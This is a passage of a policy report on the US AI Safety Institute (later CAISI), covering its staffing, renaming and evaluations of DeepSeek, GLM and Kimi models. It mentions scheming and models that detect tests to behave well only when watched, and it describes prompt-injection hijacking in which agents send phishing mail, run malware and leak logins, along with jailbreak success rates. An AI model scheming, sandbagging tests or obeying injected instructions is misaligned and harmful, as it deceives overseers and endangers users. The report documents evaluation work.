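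A researcher at a member organisation, who asked WIRED for anonymity for fear of reprisal, said the administration had shown that it no longer valued safety or fairness, and predicted that unfair and unsafe AI would follow. Another researcher, who had worked with the institute, called the change "wild" and asked what it even meant for humans to flourish, a phrase from the new text. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House and was not surprised that the plan had to be rewritten for the work "to continue to exist".

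Later coverage made the change sound more drastic. Biometric Update, a trade publication, wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. WIRED, by contrast, had described a list of expected skills, and a member can still study fairness if the word is missing from such a list. WIRED also thought it uncertain whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work. Smith (2025), in a commentary for Tech Policy Press, added that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in what models produce. She relied on WIRED for the news, so her article is not separate confirmation.

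NIST's later documents support the main point. When NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, it said the purpose was AI measurement, innovation and adoption. The expertise it sought that October included security vulnerabilities and explaining how models work, but not safety or fairness. Some safety and fairness topics remained under other headings. One of the six new task groups covers bias and other limitations of generative AI, although its stated aim is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. Coverage of discrimination against ordinary users, which had worried WIRED's anonymous researcher, is harder to find in the new plan.

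Another change may matter more to universities. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, say that the amended agreement limits members' public comments about the consortium to a set statement of a few sentences. Members may also repost NIST's announcements, but they should send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Some restriction is sensible, since a company could use its membership to imply that the government had approved its product, and the set statement says that NIST does not endorse any products. But the FAQs make no exception for academics, whose criticism would be one of the few ways for outsiders to learn whether the consortium was working well.

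### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 the institute launched a programme to develop shared technical standards for AI agents. An agent that books travel or pays bills has to use other companies' systems, and those systems need to check who sent it and what it is allowed to do. Without shared standards, each company might build its own method, and customers might not trust any of them.

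NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme with three parts. In the first, industry leads the writing of standards with government help, and the United States seeks a leading role in international standards bodies. In the second, a wider community of programmers develops open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to communicate. In the third, researchers work on the security and identity of agents. The institute runs the programme with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research.

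Outside researchers had a mostly advisory role at the launch. They could answer the institute's questions about agent security by 9 March and comment on the Laboratory's paper about agent identity by 2 April. The institute also planned meetings, starting in April, on barriers to using AI in particular industries. Universities seem best suited to the research on security and identity, but the launch announcement named no university partners and promised no grants.

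Apollo Research, one of the consortium's first members, summarises its reply to the security questions in *All Governances Papers*. It urged faster work on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also wanted ways to deal with models that can detect when they are being tested, because such a model might behave well only during the test. The institute got this useful advice for free, but the original notice in the Federal Register (2026) said only that replies "may inform" the institute's work, so it did not have to act on any of them.

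### What would outlast the institute

In principle, academics gain data, practical problems to work on and access to models, while the government gains methods and recruits. The evidence for these benefits is uneven. It is strongest for methods, because the institute took AgentDojo, a university's test, improved it and gave it back. That work also showed academics clearly which harms the government most wanted to measure.

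The evidence on access is much weaker. Companies gave the institute their unreleased models under separate agreements, and NIST's 2026 FAQs mention no such access for consortium members. The competition results went to the institute, but it is not clear how much useful data the institute has shared in return. There is no public count of researchers who joined the institute's staff through this work. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, described his time at the institute in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, but he says he is not a technical safety researcher.

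If the Commerce Department closed the institute, the extended AgentDojo would remain available, partly because the British have their own copy. The consortium could continue, since its members sign their agreements with NIST and the group no longer carries the institute's name. The Information Technology Laboratory could keep working on agent identity, and Gray Swan could hold more competitions with British help.

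The government would lose its own team for judging and updating these tests. Developers have had plenty of time to defend against the AgentDojo attacks of January 2025, so an official who ran them on a new model might see a reassuringly low success rate, as the institute did before its staff wrote new attacks.

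## The threatened layoffs and the renaming of 2025

In February 2025 the government nearly lost that team. Donald Trump had returned to office on 20 January and within days revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had set the policy behind the institute's early work. He also ordered a review, to be finished within 180 days, of everything agencies had done under it. According to Brookings, officials were to suspend, revise or rescind anything they judged a barrier to American dominance in AI.

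The revocation did not abolish the institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*), but nobody outside the administration knew what would become of it. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February after a year in the post. Dastin, reporting for Reuters, quoted her as confident that the institute's future was "bright". NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head when the cuts came. The institute's staff were not invited to the AI summit in Paris that February, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

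### What officials planned and what they did

On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. The 497, a figure from unnamed sources, included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidises US semiconductor manufacturing and research. NIST would have lost about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees.

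Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported a similar figure, roughly 500. Its sources said that some employees had received verbal notice that day, but that officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss. Some later commentary omitted that the number was undecided. Frazier (2025), for example, wrote in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that Trump had "announced" the 497 dismissals.

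NIST dismissed 73 employees on 3 March, about 15% of the number in the reported plan. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that no technical staff were among them. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same two numbers but described the 42 as people hired under a CHIPS and Science Act provision for scientific, engineering and professional staff, so some of them may have been technical. Neither report said how many of the 73, if any, worked at the institute.

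It isn't clear why the number fell so far. A federal court in California had just ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss people. The ruling dealt with other departments, not Commerce, but it may have made officials more cautious. OPM also revised its guidance to state that it was not requiring dismissals.

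Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised Biden's approach to AI safety, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the threat "did not come to fruition". Kelly is the only person named in coverage from those months as leaving the institute, and she left before the reported plan. Others may have left quietly, or turned down a job there after reading the news. The public record does not support the claim that the administration dismissed the institute's technical team in 2025.

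### Why a new office is easy to cut

A probationary employee is a civil servant with few protections against dismissal. The status typically lasts a year and applies to anyone newly hired, regardless of performance. It can also apply to experienced officials who have moved between agencies or been promoted into management.

Only a small share of an old agency's staff are on probation at any time. If the agency replaces 5% of its people each year and probation lasts a year, that share is about 5%. The institute was only 15 months old in February 2025 and had done much of its hiring in the previous year. Ball wrote that virtually all its staff were probationary. An instruction to dismiss every probationary employee, without naming either organization, would therefore have removed about 5% of the old agency's staff and nearly all of the institute's.

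OPM made the problem worse by lengthening the probationary period for some staff. On 20 January it asserted that people in the "excepted service", whom agencies hire outside the normal competitive process, had to serve two years of probation. The American Institute of Physics reported that the National Science Foundation then put employees with one-year terms back on probation. Agencies often use excepted posts to hire specialists quickly, so the longer period most affects the offices that need them.

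Axios thought it unclear whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or had found its staff the easiest to dismiss. Ease was probably a major reason, since CHIPS for America, which was also on the list, was new and full of recent recruits too. If so, the institute was in danger mainly because it was new, and any new technical office would face the same risk in its first years.

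### Pay and the routes into government

The government competes for these specialists with some of the best-paying employers in the country. A report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, sets out the pay rules. In 2025, the maximum salary was $195,200 on the General Schedule, which covers most non-executive staff, and $250,600 on the Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of senior posts. An agency could add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but salary and bonus together could not exceed $250,600. OPM can raise that limit for a post it classes as critical.

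The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* put median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, more than two and a half times the General Schedule limit. The figure comes from a website that collects pay data from employees, so it is only a rough guide. According to FAS, new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers.

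A recruit from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies to avoid a conflict of interest. Selling could cost an engineer from a fast-growing company more than the cut in salary. The institute's citizenship requirement further reduces the number of candidates, because most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute.

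Congress and OPM have created several ways around the ordinary hiring rules. Under "direct-hire authority", which OPM has approved for technical AI jobs until 2028, an agency can skip most of the usual ranking and selection procedures. Excepted-service appointments also let agencies openly recruit particular candidates. These powers speed up selection, but they don't give anyone a reason to apply.

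Temporary appointments make applying easier. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an expert to an agency, and the two can share the cost. A "special government employee" can work for the government for up to 130 days a year without giving up a private job. In December 2025 OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force, a programme of 1,000 fellows who serve for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month, which suggests that many technologists will consider government work if the term is short. But a fellow who spends six months learning to test models has only six to eighteen months left to use the skill.

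These specialists clearly care about more than money. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He still held the post in July 2026, according to Transformer. People who accept lower pay for the sake of the work are probably more sensitive than others to signs that their employer doesn't value it. Frazier warned in 2025 that experts who had considered joining the government might reconsider once they saw how little job security it offered.

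The federal government was already short of AI specialists. Biden's administration had planned to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025, and it reported 250 hires by October 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) drew on interviews inside and outside government and concluded that most of the expertise needed in an AI security crisis was outside government. It described existing federal teams, including the AI Safety Institute's, as typically small and overextended.

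### How long it would take to replace a lost team

Federal hiring "typically takes months", according to the Institute for Law & AI. The AI Safety Institute has no published average hiring time, so any estimate rests on assumptions.

Suppose the institute loses eight technical specialists. That would be a large part of the office, since the America First Policy Institute put its full-time staff at only 20 to 30 in 2026. Assume also that:

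- managers need two months to get permission to hire and to advertise the jobs;
- each round of hiring then takes four months, from applications to the first day at work;
- half the people who receive an offer turn it down, and managers can start another round only when the last one ends;
- a recruit needs six months to learn the institute's methods, and a security clearance (the background check that gives access to secret material) takes the same six months.

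| Hiring round | Vacancies | People hired | They start work | They are trained and cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | Month 10 | Month 16 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | Month 14 | Month 20 |

On these assumptions, the institute regains half its lost capacity after a year and seven of the eight people after 20 months. About 20 months also passed between the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and the government's decision to block Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026, so a team that began rebuilding at the time of the release would have been barely ready for the decision.

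The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If direct hiring cut each round to two months, the seventh recruit would be ready in month 14. If everyone accepted the first offer, all eight would be ready in month 12. But if clearance took a year, nobody could do classified work until month 18. If the layoffs had scared off candidates and only one in four accepted, the first round would bring in two people instead of four.

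The example probably understates the loss in one respect, because it assumes that someone is still there to train the newcomers. If a whole team leaves, its replacements have to regain the companies' trust and work out for themselves why their predecessors scored a test in a certain way or stopped relying on a result.

### The arguments for keeping the staff

Ball's defence of the institute carried some weight because he shared many of the administration's complaints. He thought Biden's officials had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to the end of humanity. But he argued that a government exists partly to protect people from physical harm, so it should be able to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack.

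Ball cited the companies' own publications. OpenAI had just written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic thought there was a substantial chance that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Ball argued that anyone who dismissed such risks as science fiction was implying that both companies were mistaken or lying, and ought to explain why. He conceded that a dangerous capability might cause little harm for some time, since technology spreads slowly and bioterrorism is rare.

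The practical part of Ball's argument seems the hardest to answer. The institute already had talented staff and agreements with the leading companies. If the administration closed it, officials would have to find another way to do the same work with little or no interruption, and he doubted this was worth the effort. An administration that wanted to keep the capability would also save very little by dismissing the staff and recruiting replacements.

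Mark MacCarthy argued in the commentary for Brookings that releasing poorly tested models quickly could scare buyers away and weaken American leadership, because hospitals, banks and other customers want AI products they can rely on. He wanted the institute to survive the administration's review of Biden's policies, but he didn't object to the review itself. He thought some reassessment made sense after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had come close to matching leading American models at a much lower reported cost. He also called the risk of AI destroying humanity "speculative and distracting", which shows that a person could support the institute without sharing the fears its original name suggested.

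Frazier took the administration's aims as given and argued that the layoffs would defeat them. NIST staff advise on and carry out technical policy that other officials set, so dismissing them would leave the administration with fewer people to carry out its own plans, without removing a restraint on AI. He added that state legislators might take the cuts as a sign that Washington could no longer handle AI and pass more laws themselves, the outcome many conservatives most wanted to avoid.

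His article is less reliable on the number of AI experts at risk. He treated all 497 people facing layoffs as AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. Many of the 497 worked on semiconductor subsidies, and only a small share worked at the institute.

Two former Commerce officials made a similar case to Axios. Jim Secreto, who was deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, said a new administration could change the policy but would still be better off keeping the nonpartisan technical staff to carry it out. The other, who spoke anonymously, thought losing the institute might do no visible harm at first but would later leave the government knowing dangerously little about the most powerful models. Both served in the administration that created the institute, so their support is unsurprising, but the second official's point about timing is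 a good one because a government that has stopped testing models won't know what its tests would have found.

### Cost, ideology and hidden regulation

The administration's general reason for the dismissals was to save money, but closing the whole institute would have saved only about $10 million a year. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the savings would be "trivial". A cost-cutter can reply that every small programme has defenders who say this, and that a government which spares them all will never cut anything. That is a good reason to review small programmes, but it doesn't justify choosing between them by how recently they hired their staff.

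Ball found that many people in Washington also believed the institute was trying to make AI "woke" or to censor models' output. He knew of no institute document that fit this description, and thought critics were confusing the institute with NIST, whose separate AI Risk Management Framework does deal with bias and misinformation.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made a narrower and better documented version of the charge. It pointed out that the Biden administration had tried, in a 2024 memorandum, to give the safety institute voluntary testing for "discrimination and bias". AFPI accepted that the safety institute had not worked on diversity initiatives, but feared that a later administration might force it to, and so wanted Congress to forbid such work by law. The suspicion had some basis, since the safety institute's research consortium had originally listed "AI fairness" among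 the skills it wanted from members. But the safety institute's published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did not cover fairness or diversity, so judging by the work it released, the critics were mostly wrong.

The fear of hidden regulation is that voluntary tests may not stay voluntary, even though the institute could not regulate anyone itself. Once a federal office has defined a good test, a state legislature can require companies to pass it, a court can treat failure to run it as negligence, and customers can refuse to buy without it. Biden's order had also given critics an example of compulsion by using the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies, to make companies share test results with the government.

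Ball thought the institute's lack of regulatory powers answered most of this concern, "though not all". His own hopes for the institute show why some of it remains. He imagined a hospital executive who wants to buy an AI system for health records and finds that the state regulator can only tell hospitals to "do a good job". Better tests from the institute would let the hospital compare products and let regulators replace vague rules with specific ones. Ball thought this would help companies, which now write long reports without knowing what would count as compliance. Someone who wants fewer rules might worry that the same tests would lead to more regulation.

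That person would have found some support in a 2026 draft bill that proposed giving the institute a role in licensing private auditors of AI models. The office could therefore acquire regulatory functions in time, but only through an act of Congress. Congress could still give the same powers to another agency if the institute were closed.

### The new name in June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their knowledge of AI at his confirmation hearing in January. On 3 June he announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The Georgetown Dish, a local news site, reported that he explained the change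 more mildly at an awards evening that night, saying that AI safety was "sort of an opinion-based model", whereas Commerce was the standards department.

Commentators disagreed about how much the institute had changed. *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), from the evening's hosts at the Washington AI Network, described the president as closing the old institute. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a move from safety to "secure innovation" and noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's statement, which promised that AI systems would be held to national security standards but also that such standards would no longer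 limit innovators.

Others had moved to drop the word "safety" before the Trump administration did. Britain had renamed its own institute in February and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation. Representative Obernolte had also planned a bill to rename the American institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

The centre's duties are a better guide to what changed than its new name. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave it six duties, and the institute was already doing about half of them, such as testing companies' models and coordinating with other agencies. NIST had also published a second draft of guidelines on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025.

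The centre's international duties changed more. In November 2024 the United States had launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to bring together government bodies working on the same problems. The centre, which had mainly studied the risks of American models, now had to help those models compete. Besides opposing foreign regulation, it was to secure American dominance in international standards and assess adversaries' AI systems.

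### The AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The America First Policy Institute's summary lists 15 recommended actions that the centre was to lead or support:

| Area | Examples of the centre's tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Test frontier models for national security risks, especially chemical and biological ones; study Chinese models for political bias | 4 |
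| Standards | Guide federal agencies on testing AI for their own needs; help write standards for high-security data centres | 4 |
| National security | Help companies guard against foreign and insider threats; help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects | 5 |
| Research and development | Work with other agencies on understanding and controlling models; coordinate a hackathon | 2 |

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) particularly welcomed the section on testing frontier models because it acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks. The administration's vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" five months earlier, so the section was a considerable endorsement of the institute's original work. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

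The centre had only 20 to 30 employees, or at most two for each of the plan's tasks, and they also had to handle its existing agreements and research. The America First Policy Institute said the centre had "more missions than people". The plan did not provide staff to carry out its recommendations, so a hackathon or a committee on data centres would take time from the specialists who tested models.

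The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also responded inconsistently to the complaint about ideology. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and in the same list asked the centre to study Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate". A government has good reasons to know whether a foreign model repeats propaganda from its country's rulers. But the task requires testers to judge political content, which the institute's published work under Biden had hardly touched.

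### What changed in the work

Most of the technical work continued. The centre remained in NIST and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2025, a month after the renaming, its staff were working with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. A year later, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing frontier models and doing research as it always had. These anonymous accounts are weak evidence on their own, but the OpenAI work supports them, as does the fact that Christiano was still there with "AI safety" in his job title.

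The larger changes were to what the centre worked on and whose interests it was meant to serve. Fairness was dropped from the consortium's plans, cooperation with other governments gave way to competition, and the centre became the industry's advocate as well as its tester. These changes didn't make cyber tests less accurate, but they gave officials a reason to prefer some findings to others, and the staff had just seen how easily the department could fire them.

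The clearest addition to the technical work was testing Chinese models. The centre needed no company's permission to test models that developers had released for anyone to download.

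## The evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, meaning they publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The institute, by then renamed CAISI, published its first report on such models on 30 September 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Action Plan called for one. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with American frontier models by a government agency.

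### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

The institute concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. The table shows percentage scores that CAISI published that December for most of the same models and for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

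| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
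| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

On these scores, "over 20%" understates the cyber gap. GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench challenges than V3.1, and the American lead was close to 20% only in software engineering. But the claim that DeepSeek lagged behind "U.S. models" is too broad. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

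Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

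DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Multiples like these are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 12 times a rate of 1% is a much smaller problem than 12 times a rate of 5%. The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking was clearer because it gave the average share of party talking points that the model's answers agreed with, which was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The censorship's importance to a customer therefore depends largely on the customer's language.

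The institute also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The increase started from a low base because DeepSeek released R1 that month, and a download does not show that anyone used the model.

### The reports of 2026

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and measured how far it trailed US models in months. V4 was the most capable Chinese model the institute had tested, but it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

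The institute combined the benchmarks into one number by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty.

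The institute finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

The institute then tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old.

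In July the institute and UK AISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

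The two institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is stronger evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected networks than to a well-defended company.

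### What it takes to produce a reliable score

Running an open-weight model well enough to judge it takes skill. For GLM-5.2, the institute's staff ran the weights on the institute's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. They then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a mistake in their set-up was lowering the model's performance. The prompt mattered too, since GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without one that Z.ai supplied.

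The testers also need private tasks, like those in UK AISI's 2024 cyber tests, partly because a developer may have tuned its model for the kind of question in a public benchmark. The institute therefore wrote PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The table compares some of V4's percentage scores on public tests and on tests whose questions are less widely available.

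| Benchmark | Status of the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |

V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Opus 4.6, an American model, also fell further behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, from two points to 18. Both gaps probably widened because PortBench is harder, which gives the strongest models more room to pull ahead. V4 still lost more ground than Opus 4.6 did, so DeepSeek's preparation for public tests may explain part of the difference.

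Some outside evidence supports that suspicion. The essay *The best Chinese LLMs offer* compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The Chinese models scored an average of 13.7 percentage points lower on the newer exam, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one point and Claude 4 Opus lost 2.4. The essay calls this a "dirty estimate", and the pattern had exceptions. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only two points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nine. The models are also older than V4, so the comparison can't settle the question for V4.

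Outsiders can't check a private test. The institute committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw V4's results, so it could not pick the tests on which V4 did badly. UK AISI could provide a further check by running PortBench itself and confirming the scores, without making the tasks public.

### The charge of political use

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, Axios reported. But the institute itself, according to MeriTalk, called the results preliminary, said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and denied claiming that any model was superior in general.

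Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a "political hit piece". Hartford makes "uncensored" open models, so he has an interest in the argument, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

Hartford argued that the report described a national security threat without any evidence of spyware or backdoors in the weights. He was right about the evidence, and CAISI did not claim to have found either. He also accused the institute of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with a downloaded copy, which sends nothing. He invited readers to run the model on their own computers and watch their network traffic.

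That test would not reveal the weakness the institute measured. A company can run DeepSeek on its own servers and still connect it to staff email. A criminal could then send a message that hijacks the model and steals the company's passwords, even if the model's weights contain no spyware. But this is mainly a risk to the customer, and any criminal could exploit it, so the data supported a warning to buyers much better than they supported Lutnick's general claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

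Hartford also wrote, incorrectly, that the institute had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison included gpt-oss, but not other well-known open models such as Llama and Mistral. He had a better point about bias. The institute measured how often American models repeated Chinese government narratives, but not how often any model repeated American ones.

### Checking the comparisons against the method

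The institute's finding about cost concerned the cost of doing the work. Axios reported that GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results for 35% less on average. Hartford described the finding as a claim about the price per token, the short piece of text by which companies charge, and said the institute had given no method. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

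CAISI made a similar comparison in 2026, described in the method section of the V4 report. To choose an American model, it excluded any that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two were a fairly close match, with GPT-5.4 mini scoring 749 on the ability scale and V4 scoring 800. The testers then compared what the two models cost on the tasks that both had solved.

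The rule for choosing the rival seems fair, but no single figure can describe the result, because the price difference depends on the mix of input and output. V4 cost $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used 1,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, V4 would cost about 18 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 23. With 200,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, V4 would cost about 42 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 24. The institute's method also ignores money spent on failed attempts, which could matter a great deal to a customer with difficult tasks.

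V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The institute published this under a heading that described V4 as costing less than other models of similar capability. It also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. These two findings are the best evidence that the staff reported what they measured, because an office that wrote only what American companies wanted to hear would have left them out.

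The comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report is more open to criticism. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but tested the Chinese models without any. It explained that this matched what a customer would get by downloading the Chinese weights, and acknowledged that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The choice is defensible, but it compares complete products with bare models, and a bank that downloaded GLM-5.2 could add its own filter, as Hartford advises.

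Selective publication could mislead readers even if every report is accurate. The Kimi K3 assessment and the GLM-5.2 report both came out after the June order to stop publishing model assessments, so the public may read far more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

### The size of the gap, and what the government adds

The Decoder, a technology news site, thought the institute probably had a political agenda. It read the V4 report as showing a widening gap, whereas an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. The institute wrote that American models tend to lead by "roughly 8 months". If progress speeds up, a constant lead in months becomes a growing lead in scores, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

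In the institute's next full report, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, which does not suggest a widening gap either. Two reports are too few to establish a trend, and the institute changed some of its benchmarks between them. Even the same benchmark can give different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the institute's own report and 24% in its joint report with UK AISI. The lead is probably six to eight months across the institute's range of subjects, close to nothing on the mathematics tests, and large on some difficult cyber and software tasks.

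Private firms can produce a rough estimate of this kind, so the case for a government evaluator depends on what it can do that they can't easily match. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. With those safeguards on, refusals could have made the American lead in cyberattack ability seem smaller than it was. UK AISI's part in the Kimi K3 test also makes that result more credible, because the British institute has little reason to favor American companies.

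Some politicians who wanted a tough line on China found the public reports useful. In a June letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that the institute's research on DeepSeek's security flaws helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He asked the administration to let the institute keep publishing where possible.

The length of the American lead is not very reassuring for anyone defending a network. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, and CAISI warned that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. An attacker who downloads a copy can therefore use roughly the cyber ability of a leading American model from February 2026, and no company can monitor the attack or cut off access.

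## Two directors lost in 2026

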